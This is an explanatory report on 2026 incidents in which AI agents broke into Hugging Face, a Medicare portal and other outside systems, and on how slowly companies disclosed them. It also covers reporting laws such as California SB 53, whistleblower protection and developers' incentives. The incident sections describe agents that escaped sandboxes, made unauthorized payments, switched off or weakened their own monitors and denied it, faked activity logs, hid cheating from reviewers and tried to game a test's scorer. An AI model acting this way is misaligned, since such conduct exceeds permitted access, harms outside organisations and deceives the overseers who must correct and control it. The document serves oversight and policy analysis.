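| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent takes non-public data from an Australian Medicare portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
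| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with messages, from May | Weeks before 4 September | – | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI model pays from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission, 26 June | September | – | Mid-October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites, summer | – | – | September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents switch off or weaken monitoring, 3 and 6 October | – | No outside party listed | 20 October | OpenAI |
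| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | – | – | September | Anthropic |
| Meta's case | – | – | 5 August | – |
| Google's case, May | – | – | About 19 September | Press report |

The dates are most complete for OpenAI's cases. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's first three cases came from tests going back to April, so at least three months passed between the first breach and publication. Anthropic may have been slow to detect the breaches, slow to report them, or both. Google confirmed its case about four months after it happened, and only after a press report, but the dates don't show whether Google had known for months or for days.

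### The warnings before Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents trying to pass a cybersecurity test broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

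In its technical report, OpenAI dates its discovery to 20 July. An alert the day before had led staff to investigate what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. They found Hugging Face login credentials in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

Counting from 11 July, OpenAI was slow to discover the attack, taking nine days, but it published its part in the attack quickly, one day later. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had less freedom to wait than in its other cases.

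The nine-day count also depends on what counts as discovery. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of test that later led to the attack. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store and took the store offline. OpenAI told the maker of the store's software about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

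OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI took 55 days, rather than nine, to connect the behaviour to an outside victim if we count from when any employee first saw agents misbehaving in this way. Part of what looks like slow detection was therefore a failure to pass information up the company.

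### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and publishes statistics through an online portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California), an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

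OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (Counts of 84 days combine the Californian date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.) Detection took up to 54 of those days and reporting at least 29, because OpenAI may have found the breach before 12 August.

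OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public. It wrote that a model had found a security vulnerability, read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information, and offered a briefing. Services Australia noticed the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. These delays were shorter than OpenAI's, which lasted weeks.

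Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. OpenAI had apologised by 29 September, when SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company would send an executive to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testified in Sydney on 6 October and began by apologising again.

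Kwon told the committee that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts and because the situation was new. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the breach "utterly unacceptable".

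Kwon's explanation could account for a delay of a few days, but not four weeks. The situation was no longer new by 12 August, since OpenAI had told Hugging Face about a much larger attack in July, on the day it found the first evidence. The reassurance about patients' records probably took longer to prepare than anything else in the email. OpenAI could have sent a warning first and the reassurance later, which is roughly what Kwon promised for future cases.

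OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company knew of no further cases in Australia and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

As far as is known, the inquiry has published no findings since the hearing. The most important new evidence is in the tabled documents, which give the times of the emails and show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The government therefore caused part of the wait between the email and publication. The documents cover only the correspondence that reached the government, so they don't show what OpenAI's staff discussed between 12 August and 10 September. Without knowing that, one can't judge whether the delay in that period was due to caution, neglect or reluctance. The government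 has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and the case has strengthened its plans for an AI safety law in 2027.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

OpenAI told Services Australia about a breach that nobody else had noticed. In another incident, agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki until researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, published their findings on 4 September. It acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

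Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had known for weeks, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the posts. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. This denial is narrower than the accusation, which was about executives, but the employees' evidence is not public.

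If Reuters' sources are right, this is the clearest case of withholding among the incidents. OpenAI may also have come close to making a false statement. It first responded to the report by saying that it had disclosed relevant incidents, then admitted a day later that it had not disclosed this one. "Relevant" is too vague for the first statement to be provably false, but anyone who relied on it would have been misled.

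OpenAI's defence, quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, was that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by models. This is partly fair, because the posts did no obvious serious harm and, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, did not fit neatly into the categories for which the EU's code of practice sets deadlines. But a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have been writing there.

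On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. He quoted an employee who had told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on the same day, California time, five days after the wiki report. The publicity may have led OpenAI to send the email sooner, but only its internal messages could confirm that.

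### What outsiders could check about Hugging Face

OpenAI was much more open about the Hugging Face attack. On 26 August it published a long technical report, and METR published a separate one on the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its findings. METR did its review with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk took part for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood.

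METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes unusually good access. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

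The reviewers checked whether the evidence OpenAI gave them was complete. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were already in the first set. The reviewers then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

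This work led to a somewhat different account of the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents had tried to find or steal the solutions to their test. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better as a preventive measure would not have removed that aim.

Other parts of OpenAI's account went unchecked. The reviewers could not run the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed scope also excluded the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in and OpenAI's own investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's report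 before publication. Any judgement of how slowly OpenAI's staff reacted therefore depends on OpenAI's word for when they received their warnings.

The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in these agents' work and expects it missed others. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the reasoning in the transcripts, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it notes in the text. It also says it worried that the review might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its editing decisions.

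The most serious exclusion was the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI's report called it "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". By then the company had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, and Services Australia still had not heard about it. OpenAI had recorded that breach at least three days before METR's last visit began. OpenAI and METR had agreed on the scope on 29 July, so there is no sign that OpenAI limited it to hide the Medicare case. Even so, the two reports, though careful, gave readers no reliable way to tell how many other incidents there were.

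According to a footnote in METR's report, several OpenAI researchers had told the reviewers that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. The wiki became public nine days after the report. The attack on Hugging Face may still have been an outlier in scale and coordination, but OpenAI's agents had clearly got into outside systems more than once.

METR thinks a thorough investigation would need more access than it had. According to The Decoder, METR's requirements include running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data to see how often similar incidents happened there. When the Australian parliament questioned Kwon, it did not have the transcripts or interviews that METR had, but it could question him in public and obtain the government's side of the correspondence.

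### What OpenAI disclosed in the autumn

In mid-September OpenAI published six incident reports, the first under a new disclosure framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. A month later it added four more, bringing the total to 19. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not find or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

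The four incidents added in October all dated from June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. It rated two of them critical: a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and another got into internal systems while looking up public data. A third model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it on 26 June. Most of the delay in disclosing the payment came from slow detection, since OpenAI discovered it in September, at least 67 days later, and published it roughly two to six weeks after that.

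OpenAI did not name the government website in the hospital case. This may protect the victim, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether and when OpenAI told the website's operators.

OpenAI disclosed its next cases within weeks, whereas the June incidents took months. On 3 October an agent switched off safety alerts meant for the company's security team, and on 6 October another removed its own monitor and then denied it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. OpenAI disclosed both on 20 October, 17 and 14 days later. It disclosed within ten days that an automatic grader had tried to submit fraudulent reports on 6 October. But the two monitoring cases happened during internal coding work, and OpenAI listed no outside parties affected, as Ghaffary (2026) noted in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. These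 two cases are weak evidence that OpenAI would now report another Medicare breach promptly, because it did not have to work out how to contact outsiders or wait for a government to prepare its announcement.

### What the disclosed cases reveal about the rest

A list of known incidents makes the recent past look safer than it was, because some incidents are discovered late. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and a developer finds five of them within a month and the other five after three months. At the end of October, its list would have all ten incidents from June but only five from September, although nothing had improved. OpenAI's list has this shape, with a cluster in May and June. Incidents may also have declined, because OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring. If OpenAI published the date it discovered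 each incident, readers could count the September incidents again next spring and tell whether the decline was real.

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two separate searches, and the same method could work here. If a developer finds *a* incidents, outsiders find *b*, and *m* incidents are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

If the developer finds 40 incidents and outsiders find ten, eight of which the developer also found, the total is about 50. This method assumes that the two searches are independent and that all incidents are equally easy to find, but neither is true of AI incidents. Both searches tend to find the conspicuous ones, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Outsiders also found only two of OpenAI's known cases on their own (the Hugging Face and wiki cases), which is far too few for a calculation.

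OpenAI does not seem to have known about the attack on Hugging Face when Hugging Face made it public, but according to Reuters it had known about the wiki for weeks. At the end of August, it also knew about the Medicare breach and had not told the victim or the public. The absence of a disclosure that summer was therefore not evidence that there had been no incident.

The total is probably well above 19. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, but one incident can affect many organisations, so outsiders cannot tell how many incidents this represents. OpenAI was also still searching for incidents. Kwon told the inquiry that its review went back to November 2025, and the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models examine about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI may find more incidents from that period,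 but the review does not cover earlier ones.

Victims can't be relied on to report what developers don't disclose, because they may not notice an incident themselves. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites nuclear power and civil aviation as industries that already use incident reporting. But a plane crash is obvious, while Services Australia overlooked a break-in for almost three months. When an incident is that hard to notice, the developer's own records may be the only evidence.

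The number of incidents a developer reports therefore means little unless the developer also says how thoroughly it searched. At the Sydney hearing Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Suppose 20 incidents were scattered at random through a company's records. If it searched a tenth of the records, it would have a 12% chance of finding none (0.9²⁰). If it searched half, the chance would be about one in a million. Anthropic's answer is thus much more reassuring if it searched most of its records than if it searched only a few.

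## Legal duties, voluntary commitments and staff who speak out

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report some of what happens inside their companies. As of 4 December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in force. No American AI law requires a developer to reveal that AI has sharply accelerated its research, and California's probably did not require OpenAI to report its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal. The European rules come closer to requiring developers to disclose faster research, but only to a regulator.

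### What the four laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became the template for the other two states. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to any company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, even if the company never releases the model. Most duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their own use of their models, and comply with it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a model, but not for models they keep inside the company. They can publish this summary in a system card.

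The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, which Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call a marked departure from California's 15 days. California's reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, while New York's can begin as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Illinois has a similar 72-hour rule and is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

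The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market. It adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, so a model built purely for research could fall outside the European rules but within California's.

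| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk |
| Does internal use count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Incident reports | State emergency office, within 15 days | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | EU AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
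| Imminent danger to life | Suitable authority, within 24 hours | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same | Same | Part of the risk report on a marketed model |
| What the public gets | Framework; risk summary at release | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and risk report where needed |
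| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Reporting duties in force on 4 December 2026? | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, from 1 January 2027 | No, from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Yes, since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

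A company with a turnover of $40 billion could face a European fine of $1.2 billion. California's maximum penalty for one violation is orders of magnitude smaller, about what OpenAI says it spends in two days searching its records for incidents. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly.

### Whether a developer must report faster research

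If AI doubled the pace of a developer's research and nobody got hurt, the California clause that comes closest to requiring a report would be the one on "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use of its frontier models". A large developer must send a summary of each such assessment to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

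The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Faster research is not on this list, so California's law would require it in the summary only if the developer judged it to be a cause of such a disaster, for example because people could no longer review the models' work in time.

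The public would not see the summary in any case. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements before passing it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) add in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a duty to report assessments, without minimum standards for them, rewards companies that assess less. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring developers to describe how they assess internal risks and to follow that description, but developers write the description themselves.

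The same mechanism can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to publish a report once the pace of research doubles, the state can penalise it for failing to do so. The developer can avoid this duty by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would allow a change like Anthropic's removal of its entry-level research threshold, which the company announced and explained.

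SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, which could cover selective reporting. The ban would be hard to apply to a statement like Anthropic's in August that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. California's attorney general would have to show that the statement concerned catastrophic risk or compliance, rather than just the speed of research, and that leaving out the company's doubts made a material difference. Anthropic could answer that it had acted reasonably and in good faith, which is a defence under the law, and that METR agreed the risk was low.

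New York's law contains the same clause on internal use, so the answer there is also no. But the New York office may adopt rules with "additional reporting or publication requirements", which it could use to require acceleration estimates without a new law. The office may also pass summaries of internal risks to other government bodies. California's law allows this only for incident reports and reports from employees.

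Illinois does not require a report either. The closest clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) again concerns "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The annual audits, which begin in 2028, may be more useful. An auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check its compliance and have access to unredacted versions of what it publishes. If the developer had published "less than 2" when its private estimate was just below 2, the auditor could ask whether the public wording was misleading. The developer must publish the auditor's report but may redact it.

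EU rules come closest to requiring developers to disclose that their research is accelerating. The AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their most capable models. Under the EU's Code of Practice, they must consider the ability to automate AI R&D as a possible source of those risks. Signatories must also tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop other models, and estimate when they will reach their next risk tier. A signatory whose research had doubled in pace would probably have to tell the regulator something about it. It would not have to calculate the size of the speedup or tell the public, and it might not have to report until it released the model responsible.

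*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, lists recursive self-improvement (RSI) among the challenges that California still has to respond to, and defines it as the full automation of AI R&D. A rule based on that definition would miss an acceleration like Anthropic's, in which people still direct the research. In a filing made under securities law for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold.

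### The Medicare breach under California's definition

SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", a term that New York and Illinois define in the same way. Tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. As far as is known, the Medicare breach injured nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

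The remaining possibility is deception. A developer must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Medicare agent was doing ordinary research, not a task designed to make it deceive anyone. But it attacked an outside agency, and nothing public suggests that it deceived OpenAI. OpenAI took weeks to notice the breach, which weak monitoring explains just as well as a cover-up by the agent. Although the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe, the theft of health statistics does not clearly show a greater risk of catastrophe. The duty to report therefore almost certainly did not arise, unless OpenAI's unpublished records show that the agent hid its actions from the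 company.

If California's reporting duty had arisen, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, 15 days after the latest date on which it could have discovered the breach and two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. New York's deadline, had it applied, would have expired by 15 August. Under California's law, the report would have gone to an office in California, and the state could have passed it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The law does not require anyone to warn the victim, so OpenAI could have complied fully without telling Services Australia.

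The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. Mission Local (2026) reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains this partly by an exemption for the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exemption covers only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability.

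Arnold and Llerena made a similar point in July. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public did not yet know if the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report, published 16 days after Snow gave his answer, then provided much stronger evidence. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The Hindustan Times reports that they also spent days on a way to conceal their cheating from a human reviewer who did not exist. The attack may still not meet the definition, because Arnold and Llerena consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy.

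The wording on deception better fits the October case, in which an OpenAI agent removed its own monitor and then denied doing so. That case is not known to have affected any outsiders, but it is closer to a reportable incident than the theft of a government's data.

This odd result arose because lawmakers, according to the Assembly's analysis, narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Arnold and Llerena object that the conditions are backwards, since a state needs reports to find out whether an incident involved deception or greater risk. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and safety or security failures.

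The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, because Anthropic's monitor blocked thousands of agent decisions in August alone and the state would learn little from a separate report on each. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic and aggregated reports for less urgent matters, which would avoid most of the burden of reporting each one separately. But a break-in at another organisation is rare and serious enough to justify its own report.

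In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers should have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The Medicare breach fits this description almost exactly. Such monitoring might have found the breach earlier, but a duty to monitor would not by itself require the developer to tell the victim.

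### Investigations so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He is the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The public cannot check, because the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are confidential. The state's first annual report is due from 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymous, combined information on incidents.

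The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent out requests for information that month. It can fine a company that answers a request incorrectly, though a request does not imply that the company has broken the law. This may be the most promising of the inquiries for outsiders, because the Commission can obtain internal documents and impose substantial penalties.

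A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, so it could act against false public claims about safety even though the United States has no comprehensive AI law. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. Congress can subpoena testimony and documents but cannot impose fines. Mission Local reported that month that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

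None of these American or European inquiries is known to have led to a penalty or a published finding. They show that the authorities consider the companies' conduct worth examining, but they are not yet evidence of concealment.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, have an external auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It could matter most at Meta and xAI, which have published less about their internal use of AI than Anthropic and OpenAI.

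Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he appointed Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". No company is known to have published an auditor's report under the accord. The accord's value will depend on details such as who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether the public gets the findings. Illinois law settles some of these questions. It forbids financial ties between developer and auditor beyond the audit fee, bars developers from making the fee depend on the result, and requires them to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it.

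In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required leading developers to have annual outside audits and maintain a way to shut down their models. Newsom argued in his veto message, which KQED quotes, that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

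Dario Amodei pledged on 12 September that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such access goes further than an annual audit, in which auditors mostly examine decisions the company has already made. Embedded evaluators could see a new model before staff used it widely, compare internal estimates with public statements, and notice when an incident report was overdue.

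METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic is the closest thing on record to having permanently embedded evaluators. It began before Amodei's pledge, so it does not show that the company has kept it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published findings from permanently embedded evaluators. Anthropic's redactions also showed the main weakness of the arrangement, which is that a company can limit what evaluators reveal. Embedded evaluators would be a stronger check if they could report a serious disagreement to a regulator without the company's consent.

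### What protects employees who report

Employees can reveal things that no outside evaluator thinks to ask about, but their employers have sometimes discouraged this. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the practice, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

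The next month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter in which they demanded a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI didn't involve breaking the law. They asked for anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and for protection if they went public after those channels had failed.

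SB 53 grants part of this. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves nothing illegal. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and brief their officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the report.

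The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

However, the protection covers few people. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator qualifies, but a researcher who trains models and sees progress double probably doesn't. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations, but it doesn't help them much if what they report is dangerous but legal. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the protections.

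To be protected, the employee must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Journalists are not on this list, so the law does not give staff what the 2024 letter asked for, a right to warn the public. Illinois has similar protections for covered employees, while the New York act contains none of its own. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of violations of the AI Act.

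The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people, covering contractors as well as employees throughout the United States. It would protect them for reporting violations of federal law, security failures that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a serious danger. But someone who reported only that research had accelerated would still have to explain why that was dangerous.

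### What insiders have alleged

The best-known insider to speak out in 2026 was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, where a hidden advance might appear first. According to the Hindustan Times, he wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He called the last stage of the race a "hubristic gamble" that should not be launched from a private company's Slack.

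Coxon accused the companies of recklessness and of making decisions in private that affect everyone. He did not describe a secret model, a false test result or an automated research system that Anthropic had hidden. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. So a senior employee could make a very alarming statement under his own name and keep his job. But his estimate is an opinion about the future and doesn't show what Anthropic's models can already do.

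More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a letter calling for slower development, Mission Local reports. The most specific allegations of concealment come from anonymous OpenAI employees and concern incidents such as the posts on the German wiki. No insider is known to have publicly alleged that a company is hiding a specific capability.

This silence is stronger evidence when more people would know the secret. Suppose that each person who knew had a 1% chance of revealing it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would reveal it is about 87% with 200 people (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and about 10% with ten. A model that designed and trained its successor alone would need a great deal of computing power and would probably attract the attention of many engineers, so the lack of any such allegation is some evidence that this has not happened. An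 unflattering test result that only a small team had seen could stay secret much more easily.

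## What developers gain and lose by reporting

News that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research may attract investors and alarm regulators. People who suspect companies of hiding their progress usually think the motive is to avoid regulation, while people who suspect them of exaggerating think it is to attract investment. Companies have both incentives, and economists have worked out when each should lead a company to stay silent.

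### The arguments on each side

The most obvious reason to say less is to protect trade secrets, which McCandlish cited when he defended Anthropic's redactions. Developers also have a financial reason. Anthropic's draft prospectus, which tells potential investors about the company and its risks, called safety work "resource-intensive", according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The draft said that Anthropic had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety, and that new models drive its revenue. Crossing a threshold that requires costly safeguards or delays a release is therefore expensive, so a developer has a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed one.

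Liability also discourages openness. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic listed among its risks that customers could sue over harm done by AI agents, even agents the customers had set up or supervised themselves. A published admission that the developer knew of a fault would help such customers in court. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any AI company could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, each company also benefits when its rivals keep their incidents quiet.

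Those who argue that companies exaggerate point first to their valuations. A prospectus is a sales document as well as a disclosure, so sceptics may read a claim to be close to self-improving AI as marketing, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) points out. Fortune (2026) noted that Favaro and Clark's June essay on self-improvement appeared just as Anthropic was preparing to go public. Anthropic had submitted its first confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, three days before the essay appeared.

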